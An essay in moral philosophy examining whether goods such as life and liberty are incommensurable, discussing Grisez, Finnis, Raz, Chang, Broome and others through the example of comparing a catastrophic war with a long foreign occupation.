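People act for definite purposes, such as losing twenty pounds or getting an enemy to surrender. In *A Contemporary Natural-Law Ethics*, Grisez (1989) asked what makes such purposes worth pursuing. Someone loses weight for the sake of health, and an army may force a surrender for the sake of peace. Nobody ever finishes pursuing health or peace, even after the diet or the war ends.

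We can find the basic goods by asking why someone is doing something, and then asking why again. Suppose a woman enters a contest to win it, wants to win for the prize money, and wants the money so that she can visit a friend. The questions stop there, because friendship needs no further reason. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, think this procedure leads to seven categories of basic good:

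1. Life, including health, safety and having children
2. Knowledge and the experience of beauty
3. Excellence in work and play
4. Harmony between people, such as friendship and peace
5. Harmony among a person's own feelings
6. Harmony between a person's judgements, choices and conduct
7. Harmony with God or some other more-than-human source of meaning

The authors consider these goods self-evident and offer no proof of them, but they defend the list. They leave out wealth and winning because people want these for the sake of other things, and they leave out pleasure because they do not regard it as a reason for acting in itself. They also argue that nobody can consistently treat knowledge as a mere means, because anyone who argues for that view already treats the truth about it as worth knowing.

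They argue that no basic good, considered simply as such, is better than another, because basic goods have no common measure. If two basic goods had one, either they would be the same kind of thing, and so not separate categories, or both would reduce to some deeper good that measured them, and so would not be basic.

At most, this shows that the basic goods have no common unit. It assumes that we can compare two goods only by measuring something they both contain, but people often rank things without doing that. Robert Koons, who also draws on Thomas Aquinas, agrees in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that no single measurable thing underlies all value. He still thinks any rational person can see that saving a young life matters more than trivial play.

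The argument is also about goods in the abstract, whereas a war and an occupation are particular outcomes. Someone could think that neither life nor friendship is better as such, but that 50 million deaths are worse than one broken friendship. To rule this out, the authors need a separate thesis about particular instances of goods, and they admit that they had sometimes confused the two. In their example, a person choosing a holiday may have the same reasons for going to the beach as for going to the mountains, yet each place has some appeal that the other lacks. They say that even two instances of the same good are incommensurable in this sense.

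Many things are incommensurable in this sense. Suppose one war kills 50 million people and another kills the same 50 million and one more. These wars can be compared, because the first spares everyone the second spares. But if the second war kills 60 million entirely different people, each war spares millions whom the other kills, so each outcome has something the other lacks. The two are then incommensurable by this definition, even though only lives are at stake. The same would be true if the first war killed one person and the second killed 500 million others. Almost anyone could say which of those was worse, so two outcomes can be incommensurable in this sense and still have an obvious ranking.

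### Where liberty fits

Liberty is not on the list of basic goods. Grisez and colleagues treat being free to do as one pleases, like winning and wealth, as a means to other things. Grisez called liberty "a great good, but not basic", because it does not fulfil people by itself but allows them to pursue the truth, worship as they think right and live in friendship. So on this theory, a conflict between life and liberty is not a conflict between two basic goods.

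This matters because the theory allows basic goods to outrank instrumental ones. Grisez accepts the remark that life outweighs property rights, explaining that property is only a means, which ought to serve people. The legal philosopher Robert George (1992), in *Does the "Incommensurability Thesis" Imperil Common Sense Moral Judgments?*, gave a similar answer to a critic named Wright, who had appealed to the common-sense belief that choices between options supported by reasons are often not arbitrary. George replied that Wright had overlooked the difference between basic and instrumental values, and that the incommensurable values are the basic ones. If liberty were a means in the way property is, the theory would seem to rank life above it and so support "better red than dead", the slogan Grisez rejected.

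The authors can avoid this by pointing to the basic goods that subjugation damages. Grisez thought that a settled relationship between exploiters and the people they exploit is a sort of peace, but a radically defective one. An occupation therefore damages the basic good of harmony between people, as well as any worship, study or friendship the occupier prevents. The conflict is then between life and these other goods. But on this account, how much people lose depends on what the occupier does, and Grisez thought that several of these goods might fare no worse under Soviet rule. If he was right, the case for calling subjugation a frightful evil has to rest largely on the deaths, the exploitation and the defective peace.

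### The argument from choice

The main argument starts from what happens when people deliberate. In *Choice and Consequentialism*, Grisez (1977) gave the example of someone who could go to hear another conference paper or visit a nearby spa. Both options are attractive and neither offers everything the other does, so the person has to deliberate. If one option offered everything the other did and more, there would be nothing to deliberate about. Grisez concluded that consequentialists contradict themselves when they say both that goods have a common measure and that people can deliberately choose the lesser good.

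Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, restated the argument with more care. (Proportionalism is a Catholic relative of consequentialism, and the authors treat the two as the same for this purpose.) In outline, it goes as follows:

1. A moral norm has to guide people who face at least two options and have a reason to choose each.
2. The consequentialist norm does this by identifying the option that promises unqualifiedly more good, or less bad.
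3. An option with unqualifiedly more good contains every benefit its rivals offer, and more.
4. So people who know which option this is have no reason left to choose a rival.
5. So they no longer face the kind of choice that a moral norm has to guide.

If the argument works, consequentialist advice is never useful, because people who knew which option had more good would no longer have a real choice. Grisez said in 1983 that a judgement that one option has more good would prevent the wrong choice rather than forbid it.

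Grisez accepted that people can talk sensibly about the greater good. A driver who only wants to get to New York quickly can work out that Interstate 95 North is the best road. Someone who can kill two birds with one stone gets all the benefit of killing one, and more. He thought that people in such cases choose only in the sense that a computer does.

Grisez believed in free will, which many consequentialists have denied, but he said the argument needed only the familiar experience of deliberating and choosing. He thought that a consequentialist like John Stuart Mill could not hold both that people necessarily choose what seems to be the greater good and that they ought to choose it. Mill could answer that people are often wrong about which good is greater, and that a moral theory can correct them. Grisez replied that an honest mistake in calculation is not a moral wrong. That is true, but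 a government that wanted only to avoid the worse disaster, and did not know which one was worse, would still find a method for working that out very useful.

Even if consequentialism could not serve as a moral theory, it would not follow that neither disaster is worse. The natural-law argument reaches that conclusion by adding two premises: people have reasons on both sides of serious choices, and these reasons would vanish if anyone knew which option was better.

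### Jane's second house

Robert McKim and Peter Simpson attacked this last step in *On the Alleged Incoherence of Consequentialism* (1988). They imagined Jane, a utilitarian who can either buy a second house or give the money to poor people in the third world. She judges that giving the money away would do more good, but she wants the house and buys it. This seems to be an ordinary case of knowing what is better and doing what is worse, yet the argument appears to imply that it is impossible.

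Boyle and colleagues replied that if Jane knows that giving the money away is unqualifiedly better, she can still set reason aside and buy the house on an urge, but she cannot buy it for a reason. They distinguish emotional motives from rational ones. People have an emotional motive when a feeling draws them towards something, whether or not they see any benefit in it. They have a rational motive when they see some benefit in it, such as health or friendship, for themselves or for others.

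In this 1990 reply, Grisez and his colleagues conceded that a person can deliberately follow a feeling without finding any rational ground for doing so, which Grisez had thought debatable in 1983. The 1983 version of the argument required only that a person be able to choose the wrong option, and the concession means that Jane can. She knows what she ought to do, is tempted and gives in. A consequentialist norm would forbid her choice without preventing it. So Grisez and his colleagues can no longer say, as he did in 1977, that nobody could do moral evil if goods had a common measure.

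They answer that this does not help consequentialists, whose method is supposed to settle conflicts between reasons. Nobody needs that method to learn that reason should prevail over an urge. This describes the consequentialists' aim fairly, but it does not explain why a choice should stop being morally significant when all the reasons are on one side. People do terrible things out of anger or spite without seeing any good in them, and we still blame them. Luban (1990), in *Incommensurable Values, Rational Choice, and Moral Absolutes*, accepts that values are incommensurable but rejects Finnis's claim that a choice would lack moral significance if reason could decide it.

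McKim and Simpson also suggested that Jane can look at her options from two points of view. Giving the money away is better from the point of view of impartial benevolence, and buying the house is better from that of her own interests. Consequentialists must measure all goods from the impartial point of view alone. In Chang's terms, Jane has two covering considerations, and each gives a clear ranking.

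Boyle and colleagues treated this as agreement with them. If Jane has to choose between two points of view that have no common measure, her choice involves incommensurability, as they had said it must. They also asked why anyone should prefer the impartial point of view. They argued that only people who already take that point of view would accept a consequentialist reason, while any other kind of reason would make consequentialism depend on a principle outside itself, so it could not be a general theory of how to choose.

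The dilemma is a serious problem for any consequentialist who hopes to convince an egoist. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought he could not prove that reason puts the general good above one's own good. But this problem has little to do with comparing mass death and political subjugation. Both matter from the impartial point of view, and a conflict between that point of view and self-interest does not prevent us from ranking them. An official with no personal stake in either disaster could still ask which was worse.

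### Does a greater good include the lesser?

The whole argument now depends on the claim that if one good is greater than another without qualification, it includes the lesser good. Boyle and colleagues say this follows from "the very logic of commensuration". Some comparisons do work like this. A cheque for 2,000 dollars will buy everything a cheque for 1,000 dollars will, so nobody has a reason to prefer the smaller one.

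In other comparisons, the larger option lacks something the smaller one offers. A scale can show precisely that a 20-kilogram sack of potatoes is heavier than a 5-kilogram bag of rice, but anyone who wants rice still has a reason to take the lighter bag. Natural-law theorists could reply that people want more from food than weight. If weight were all they wanted, they would have no reason to take the rice. Similarly, if goodness were a single substance and people wanted only as much of it as possible, a smaller amount would offer nothing that a larger one lacked.

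This reply has some force against the theory that people want only one thing, but consequentialists don't need that theory. Suppose the house would bring Jane's family 40 units of well-being and the gift would bring strangers 1,000. The gift does 960 units more good, but none of the 1,000 goes to Jane's children. The authors mention family holidays and closer ties with her husband and children as benefits the house might bring. Those benefits give her a reason to buy it, and she still has that reason after seeing the larger figure. A utilitarian thinks Jane ought to choose the option with the larger total, but can admit that the total doesn't determine what she cares about.

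The authors describe the case in nearly the same way. They say Jane has a choice because the benefits of the gift, "however great", do not include those of the house, and they infer that the gift cannot be unqualifiedly better. But the facts fit equally well with the view that the gift is better and that Jane's reason for buying the house is real but weaker. A reason often remains a reason after it is outweighed. A man who misses lunch with a friend to help an injured cyclist still had a reason to be at lunch, and he will apologise afterwards even if he is sure he did the right thing.

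So the argument shifts between two meanings of "unqualifiedly more good". If the phrase means that one option has every benefit of its rivals and more, the authors are right that no reason to choose a rival remains. But consequentialists seldom claim this about an option and do not need to. If the phrase means that one option is better overall, even allowing for what it lacks, there can still be a reason to choose a rival, and the norm has a choice to guide. The argument does not prove that Jane's options are unranked on either meaning.

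Consequentialists still have to explain how anyone could know that one option is better overall. Grisez thought that rough estimates were no help, because an estimate is a guess based on experience with measurement, and nobody can describe how to measure goods against one another. This goes too far, since people knew that some days were hotter than others long before anyone could have described a thermometer. His challenge is harder to answer when the comparison is close, because without a thermometer, two people who disagree about whether today is hotter than yesterday may have no way of settling it.

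### What free will requires

Boyle and Grisez had also argued, with Olaf Tollefsen in *Free Choice* (1976), that free will itself depends on incommensurable goods. They reasoned that a free person must be able to choose either option in exactly the same circumstances, and that either choice must make sense. If one option were plainly better, choosing the other would make no sense. Since options are hardly ever exactly equal, people who often choose freely must often face unranked options.

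Koons thinks this could show only that some pairs of options are unranked, which he accepts. The authors need the much stronger view that options serving different basic goods are never ranked by their value alone. Some defenders of free will, such as Robert Kane, hold that only a few life-shaping choices are free and that people's character, or the obvious superiority of one option, determines the rest. Koons is not sure that freedom is so rare. But even if it is common, the stronger view would be refuted by a few cases in which reason required choosing one good over a different one.

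People may also be free because of what they do not know. If they cannot tell which option is better, they can sensibly choose either, even though one is better. Or their freedom may lie in where they direct their attention, since options usually have many features and can look better or worse depending on which features a person focuses on. On both accounts, people choose freely between options that have a ranking.

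Another of Koons's objections is particularly relevant to choices about war. Suppose all outcomes can be ranked from best to worst, but no scale measures the distances between them. As with the earlier ranking of peace, subjugation and war, we often can't tell from the ranking alone which risk to take. Nearly every decision involves some risk, including the decision to stop deliberating, because a little more thought might always turn up something important. So people could have reasons on both sides of nearly every choice even if they agreed on the whole ranking. An official who was certain that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet rule could still deliberate freely about whether to keep the deterrent.

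Koons adds that one can reject consequentialism without accepting the incommensurability thesis. Consequentialism implies that outcomes are comparable, but it could be false even if they are. Many philosophers reject it because they think that it ignores the differences between persons, or that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

He also suggests his own way of ranking different goods. Other things being equal, a nearly perfect instance of one good is better than a marginal instance of another, so excellence in painting is worth more than mediocrity in singing. This would explain why killing 50 million people is worse than censoring a newspaper for a week. It helps much less in comparing the war with the fifty-year occupation, because each would take away a large amount of something important.

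Koons thinks that Finnis relies on comparisons of this kind. Finnis wants people to pursue the basic goods together, so as to contribute to "integral human fulfilment". Koons takes this to require a balanced life, in which the tenth hour of play in a day is worth much less than the first hour of work. It would then be rational to prefer some mixtures of goods because they were better overall. Grisez described integral human fulfilment differently, as an ideal that guides choices, not a supreme good or a state of affairs that anyone could bring about. His version avoids the inconsistency, but it lacks a natural explanation of why ten hours of play and no work makes a bad day.

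### Do people rank goods by choosing?

The American Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick gave the more practical reply that people do rank goods, whatever philosophers may say about common measures. "Somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate," he wrote, in a passage that Grisez quotes. His example was going to war to protect freedom, which means being willing to sacrifice life for it.

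Grisez agreed that people rank goods in such cases, but he thought they did so in the choice itself. People who have chosen war say that it was a lesser evil than losing their liberty, because the good they chose has become part of their personal scale of values. He argued that a method of moral judgement has to tell people what is right before they choose, so a ranking that comes from the choice is a rationalisation. McCormick also wrote that spontaneous and instinctive judgements are a more reliable test than argument, and Grisez took this as an admission that there was no rational method.

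Grisez did allow that an earlier choice can properly settle a later one. For example, a man deciding whether to leave his wife for his secretary can settle the question by keeping to his marriage. Grisez said that a moral principle decides this case, without anyone measuring the benefits of the two relationships. Koons doubts that personal commitments can do much to settle later choices in the authors' theory, because the authors allow people to change their priorities by a later choice.

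Grisez's account fits part of the argument between Russell and Hook. Each had strong commitments, and neither could give the other a decisive reason to change his mind about survival and freedom. The account fits less well with judgements about events that nobody can now choose. A historian can judge that the Black Death was a worse disaster than a year of press censorship in one small state, and her choices are not what made it worse. Grisez could trace her judgement to earlier commitments, but people with almost entirely different commitments would agree with her.

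McCormick's example does not settle the hard cases either. Some people go to war for their freedom and others surrender to save lives, and both groups have ranked the goods in McCormick's sense. Their behaviour shows that ranking is psychologically possible, but not whether either group has ranked the goods correctly or whether a correct ranking exists.

### Arguments for and against the deterrent

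In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), Finnis, Boyle and Grisez concluded that nuclear deterrence was unjustifiable. They based this on an absolute ban on intending to kill innocent people, not on a forecast that disarmament would turn out better. The New York Review of Books reports that they thought a West without nuclear weapons could at best expect the position of Finland, which had to defer to Moscow in foreign affairs, and at worst the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia.

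Boyle and colleagues rejected consequentialist arguments both for and against the nuclear deterrent. They thought both camps made the mistake of giving reasons for their own policy and then announcing that these outweighed the reasons for the other. Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, brought the same charge against Catholics who admitted that the deterrent was evil but wanted to tolerate it as a lesser evil until both sides disarmed.

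In his lecture of about the same time, Grisez argued that nobody could foresee the results of each policy and measure the harms against the benefits. Disarmament might cause immense harm and misery, while deterrence risked a calamity that some people thought could end life on earth. Grisez treated the difficulty of predicting the results and the difficulty of comparing them as one problem. Better information about Soviet plans or the chance of an accidental launch would make the results easier to predict, but it would not help anyone judge how bad each disaster would be. If deaths were all that mattered, the disasters could be measured on one scale, but the results would be just as hard to predict. Uncertainty about the future is therefore no evidence that the two disasters lack a common scale.

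The argument from choice does not provide that evidence either. On the invented figures used earlier, disarmament made war somewhat less likely and subjugation much more likely. Each policy has an advantage the other lacks, so they are incommensurable by the authors' definition. The policies would still be incommensurable if disarmament cut the risk of war from 30 per cent to 1 per cent and raised the risk of subjugation only from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent. The authors would call a policy unqualifiedly better only if it lowered one risk without raising the other or giving up any other benefit. They accept that people can use such comparisons to discard options early in deliberation.

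Most people who feared both disasters would find the choice much easier if disarmament removed nearly all of a 30 per cent risk of war. The natural-law definition treats the two cases alike, because it depends only on whether each policy has some advantage, not on how large that advantage is. To show that a particular war and a particular occupation are unranked, an argument would have to take account of how much people lose in each.

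## The small-improvement argument and the replies to it

The small-improvement argument does take account of how much people lose, because it starts from two particular options and makes one of them slightly better. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and supposed that neither career was better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would have to be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the original careers can't have been equally good. Raz called this pattern the "mark of incommensurability", and Andersson and Herlitz trace the present debate to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce had published a similar argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

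### From careers to disasters

Chang gave the argument its name and its general form. If A+ is a slightly improved version of A, the argument runs:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, and none of the three ordinary verdicts is true.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject the conclusion but agree that it follows from the premises.

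Suppose a war kills 50 million people, an occupation subjugates 250 million people for fifty years but kills nobody, and neither seems worse than the other. Evacuating one town would cut the deaths in the war by a thousand, which would plainly be an improvement. But people who could not rank the war against the occupation before would hardly say that the evacuation made the war the less bad of the two. If they are right, the war and the occupation were not equally bad. The same argument applies if the occupation is shortened by a week instead.

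Nobody is likely to dispute the second premise, since the smaller war spares a thousand people and harms nobody else. The other two premises are easier to doubt. According to each, one outcome is not better than another, and people can easily believe this just because they have failed to see that the first is better.

### A ranking that nobody knows

The American legal philosopher Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz in 1989. He thought that one of the three ordinary verdicts is always true, though it may be hard to know which. Suppose a reporter in a helicopter sees crowds in two squares and can't tell which is larger. If ten people leave one square, she still can't tell. The small change leaves her uncertain, just as Raz described, yet one crowd is larger than the other or they are the same size. So if a thousand deaths would not let us decide between the war and the occupation,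 that is no evidence that the two are unranked.

The reporter could settle her question by counting, but nobody has described what would settle the question about the war. Chang adds the example of a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Aye and Bea. The committee members read all the candidates' work, argue about it and collect opinions from around the world. They then conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent than the other. They do not feel uncertain about this, and they believe they have evidence for it. If careful people often reach this conclusion, anyone who says they are always mistaken should be able to explain the mistake.

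This reply is more convincing for job candidates than for disasters. Few people have compared nuclear war and subjugation with that much care, and those who thought hardest about it, like Russell and Hook, usually concluded that one was worse. We therefore have little evidence that people conclude "neither is worse" after long reflection.

Chang has another version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Applied to the occupation, it starts with a series of wars, each killing a thousand more people than the one before. The first kills a thousand people and is less bad than the occupation. The last kills five billion and is worse. Suppose a thousand extra deaths can never turn a war that is less bad than the occupation into one that is worse. Then at least one war in the series is neither. It can't be exactly as bad as the occupation, because then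 a war with 500 fewer deaths would be less bad, a war with 500 more would be worse, and the two would differ by only a thousand deaths. So that war and the occupation are unranked.

But Regan would have no reason to accept that a thousand deaths can never make this difference. A few grains of sand can tip a nearly level balance from one side to the other, and nobody infers that the two pans had no ranking by weight. If badness works like weight, a thousand deaths could tip a close comparison. To rule this out, Chang would need an independent reason to think that badness does not work like weight.

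Regan also argued that practical reason requires complete comparability, at least for "good" in the philosopher G. E. Moore's sense. But even if people have to assume that a ranking exists when they deliberate, that does not show that one exists. His objection to Raz is stronger because it explains why we might accept the premises even if they were false. Still, it does not help us find the ranking, so a government that accepted it would be no closer to knowing which disaster would be worse.

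### Borderline cases of "worse"

If the comparison is indeterminate, the argument fails for a different reason, because its premises are never all true on the same precise meaning of "worse". Each precise meaning makes the occupation exactly as bad as a war with a particular number of deaths. If that number is 40 million, our war is worse than the occupation, and if it is 60 million, the occupation is worse, so the first premise is false in both cases. The first premise is true only if the number is exactly 50 million. But then sparing a thousand people makes the war less bad than the occupation, so the third premise is false.

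Dorr and colleagues suggest why the premises still sound right. We might say of a man with thinning hair that he isn't bald, but he isn't not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, so we presumably mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. "Neither the war nor the occupation is worse" may likewise mean only that neither is definitely worse, so one of them may still be worse. As evidence, they point out that philosophers rarely assert the premises outright. Parfit wrote that we "might claim" that neither of two things is better, and Chang asks readers to suppose that we "rationally judge" it.

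Chang objects that people can settle a borderline case by arbitrary stipulation. Suppose Jack has to put Herbert, whose hair is thinning, in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". He may as well toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack and Jill disagree about whether breaking a promise would be morally worse than forgoing a great deal of happiness for others, tossing a coin would not answer their question. The same seems true of the war and the occupation, since Russell and Hook were not proposing different ways to use the word "worse".

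This shows that the choice between precise meanings can matter, but it's less clear that borderline cases never matter. "Slavery" has borderline cases, such as forced labour with small wages and a fixed term. Two historians who disagree about whether a particular labour camp held slaves may both have serious arguments, even if the word's meaning doesn't settle the case. Dorr and colleagues make a similar point about careers. It is vague which careers are good, and disputes about whether a career barely counts as good seem no less substantive than disputes about which of two careers is better. Chang replies that if some borderline cases are open to real argument, we need a new account of vagueness to explain them.

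### Broome's collapsing principle

So far indeterminacy is only a possible explanation. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), Broome tried to show that it is the only one, given that comparisons have vague boundaries. He relied on his collapsing principle, which applies to any comparative, such as "worse", "heavier" or "more creative". For "worse", the principle is that if "y is worse than x" is false, and "x is worse than y" is not false, then "x is worse than y" is true. The idea is that the slightest asymmetry is enough to make x worse, just as an object is heavier if the scales tip even slightly towards it.

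Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, explains Broome's argument by comparing a job in philosophy with banking jobs at different salaries. We can do the same with the occupation and wars of different sizes. Suppose the occupation is unranked against wars that kill between about 20 million and about 80 million people. These limits are approximate because it would be strange if a single death marked the edge of the range. For a war near the upper edge, it is indeterminate whether the war is worse than the occupation or unranked against it. On either possibility, the occupation is not worse than the war, so "the occupation is worse" is false. "The war is worse" is indeterminate, so it is not false. By the collapsing principle, the war is therefore worse. The same reasoning applies to every war near the upper edge, so the edge isn't vague.

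Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore hold either that the unranked range has perfectly sharp edges, or that no pairs are strictly unranked and the whole range consists of borderline cases. Broome thought sharp edges were not credible and chose the second view.

Erik Carlson objected to the collapsing principle with the example of two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal in every way except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. It may be indeterminate whether rhetoric is part of being a good philosopher. If so, Beth is definitely not the better philosopher, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is. The principle implies that Alf is better, even though it is unsettled whether his one advantage counts. Broome replied that Carlson simply assumes that this kind of indeterminacy is possible, which the principle rules out.

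Elson's own counterexample is harder to dismiss. He calls one set of men "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A has ten tall men, set B has ten tall men and one borderline case, and set C has eleven tall men. A is definitely not settaller than B, but it isn't false that B is settaller than A. By the collapsing principle, B is therefore settaller than A, which means that B's eleventh man is tall. By the same reasoning, C is settaller than B, which means that B's eleventh man is not tall. So the principle leads to a contradiction if even one man is borderline tall. Broome could avoid this by denying that there are borderline cases, but then incommensurability could hardly consist of them.

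Dorr and colleagues found a counterexample that uses weight, which is also what makes the principle attractive. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and at some moment it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and the statue is certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together. Applying the principle twice implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze but lighter than the bronze and crown together, as if only some of the crown had become part of the statue.

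These examples are enough to reject the principle as Broome stated it. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) also doubts that vagueness rules out unranked pairs, and gives a formal model that allows both. On such a view, the occupation could be strictly unranked against a war that kills 50 million people, while it is indeterminate whether the occupation is unranked against one that kills 80 million.

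The indeterminacy reply can be defended without the collapsing principle. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these comparisons, and he does not rely on the principle. Everyone already accepts that "worse" has borderline cases, so anyone who also posits strictly unranked outcomes should say what these explain that vagueness cannot. Chang's point about arbitrary stipulation is the best available answer, but it depends on a contested account of borderline cases.

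### Chang's chaining argument

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks it leaves room for parity. Her defence of parity begins with Michelangelo and a series of imaginary sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect relevant to creativity, ending with the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang claims that if two very different things are comparable, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable. It follows that Mozart is comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

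The same argument would start with a war that kills a thousand people, which is plainly less bad than the occupation, and add a thousand deaths at a time. If no step makes the war and the occupation incomparable, they are still comparable when the war kills 50 million. If the small-improvement argument has already shown that neither is worse and that they are not equally bad, they must be on a par.

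This looks like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable" just as the puzzle depends on the vagueness of "heap". Chang foresaw this objection and points out that some arguments of this form are sound, such as the argument that every number we reach by repeatedly adding one to zero is a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because things do not seem to be more or less comparable in the way that people are more or less bald, though she admits that this may not be decisive.

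If adding a thousand deaths could never turn a war that is less bad than the occupation into one that is not, the same series of steps would lead to the absurd conclusion that a war that kills five billion people is less bad than the occupation. So at some point, a thousand more deaths must make the war no longer less bad than the occupation, or make it a borderline case. Chang must explain why a thousand more deaths cannot make the two incomparable in the same way. She answers that comparable things differ in value in some way, even if the difference is zero, while incomparable things have no such difference. She finds it hard to believe that a slight change in one respect could remove the difference altogether.

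Yet she allows an exception that matters here. Economists often use the Pareto rule, which ranks one state of affairs above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The rule does not rank two states if some people do better in one and others do better in the other. By this rule, a small change can make a comparable pair incomparable. The earlier occupation killed 10,000 dissidents. A war that kills 9,999 people and leads to only ten years of emergency rule is better than that occupation for both life and liberty. If the war kills 10,001 people instead, it is still better for liberty but worse for life. The two extra deaths make the pair incomparable for someone who thinks that life and liberty cannot be balanced against each other.

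Chang therefore limits her argument to cases where people can balance one consideration against another. But the natural-law philosophers deny that anyone can balance life against the goods that subjugation damages. The chaining argument cannot refute them, because anyone who applies it here must already assume that such balancing is possible.

Another difficulty is that a large enough change in one respect may introduce a new kind of loss. A war that kills a thousand people leaves a nation's language and customs intact, but one that kills 50 million may destroy a people. The wars would then differ in more than the number of deaths, so even if one were comparable with the occupation, the next might not be. Chang replies that her argument needs only one series without this complication. One such series is enough to show that parity is possible, but not that any particular war and occupation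 are on a par.

In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot rejects parity for a more practical reason. He thinks treating these cases as a kind of imprecise equality hides the difficulty of justifying an important decision. If two policies each serve an important value and nobody can say how much weight each value deserves, calling the policies comparable does not provide the weights.

### What ordinary comparisons imply

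Dorr and colleagues think that all comparatives in ordinary language obey a principle they call Comparability. Under this principle, if two things are both capable of being good to some degree, then one of them is at least as good as the other, and the same holds for "bad", "beautiful", "funny" and other such adjectives. They defend it partly by looking at which inferences sound valid. For example, it sounds valid to infer from "the occupation was not as bad as the war" that the war was worse. If the two were unranked, the first statement would be true and the second false. Each would also be not as bad as the other, which sounds like nonsense.

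Dorr and colleagues use conditional sentences to test whether "as bad as" presupposes that the two things are comparable, which would explain why the inference works whenever the phrase is appropriate. "Even if Sue stops smoking" presupposes that Sue smokes. But a teacher can say that Taylor will get only an A minus even if her paper is as good as Kyle's, and nobody would reply that the papers might be incomparable. So "as good as" does not seem to presuppose comparability in the way this explanation requires.

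Their other main argument starts from the principle that if one thing is extremely bad and another is not, the first is worse. Imagine a series of wars, each killing a thousand more people than the last, and suppose that at some point the wars become extremely bad. Take the last war that is not extremely bad and the first that is. People who believe in unranked outcomes would expect some occupation to be unranked against both, since the wars differ by only a thousand deaths. But if that occupation is extremely bad, it is worse than the smaller war. If it is not extremely bad, the larger war is worse than it. Either way, the occupation is ranked against one of the wars.

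Believers in unranked outcomes could say that no occupation is unranked against both wars at that point. But the point isn't special. If we used "very bad" or "one of the worst disasters in history" instead, unranked outcomes would have to disappear at a different point in the series for each phrase. With enough such phrases, there would be hardly any unranked outcomes left.

The better response is to reject the principle that an extremely bad disaster is worse than one that is not extremely bad. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) defend the possibility of incomparability against arguments of this kind. The principle could fail if, for example, "extremely bad" means at least as bad as a war that kills 50 million people. That war is then extremely bad. An occupation that is unranked against it is not at least as bad, so it is not extremely bad, but the war is still not worse than the occupation.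 This is coherent, though it means giving up a principle that sounds obvious.

Dorr and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the small-improvement argument persuades people. A hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that, in that case, teaching one more class would have given one of them the better CV. The committee meant that the CVs were about level by the rough standard it was using. Someone who says that neither the war nor the occupation is worse may also be using a rough standard, perhaps one that ignores differences of less than several million deaths. When we then consider that a war with a thousand fewer deaths is better, we switch to a finer standard, so all three premises sound true, but not by the same standard.

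It is unclear how much this matters outside the study of language. Dorr and colleagues think that hard comparisons are borderline cases, so they would say that either the war is worse, the occupation is worse, or the two are equally bad, but might add that it is indeterminate which. They also allow that people can define a relation that leaves some pairs unranked. For instance, we could call one disaster "clearly worse" only if it is worse on every reasonable weighting of life and liberty. The war is worse on many of these weightings and the occupation on many others, so neither is clearly worse, even if one is worse in the ordinary sense. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw controversial conclusions about preference, belief and choice from Comparability, and acknowledge that critics may treat these conclusions as further reasons to reject it.

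### Extreme cases and the middle band

Two extreme cases are enough to refute the claim that no loss of life can be compared with any loss of liberty, even without these replies. A one-hour curfew is plainly less bad than 100 million deaths, and enslaving a billion people for several centuries is plainly worse than ten deaths. Both judgements would be false if life and liberty were incomparable in every amount.

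Both examples are needed, because someone who gave either value absolute priority would accept only one of them. To compare liberty with life in the slavery example, we also have to imagine that nobody dies earlier than they otherwise would have. Masters usually kill some of the people they enslave, and those deaths alone could make slavery worse. Even without them, hardly anyone would think that ten deaths were worse than centuries of slavery for a billion people.

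Chang calls comparisons of this kind nominal-notable and thinks they almost always succeed. Boot thinks many important comparisons fail, but agrees that they succeed when the difference on one side is trivial. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, a society with much more liberty than another and only slightly less equality is the better society, other things being equal.

Carlson (2003) distinguishes total incomparability, in which nothing of one kind is comparable with anything of another, from partial incomparability. He suggests that a very successful career as a stuntman might be definitely better for someone than a very poor career as a philosopher, and that a very successful career as a philosopher might be definitely better than a very poor one as a stuntman. Perhaps the careers are incomparable only when they are about equally successful. The extreme cases show that life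 and liberty are at most partially incomparable.

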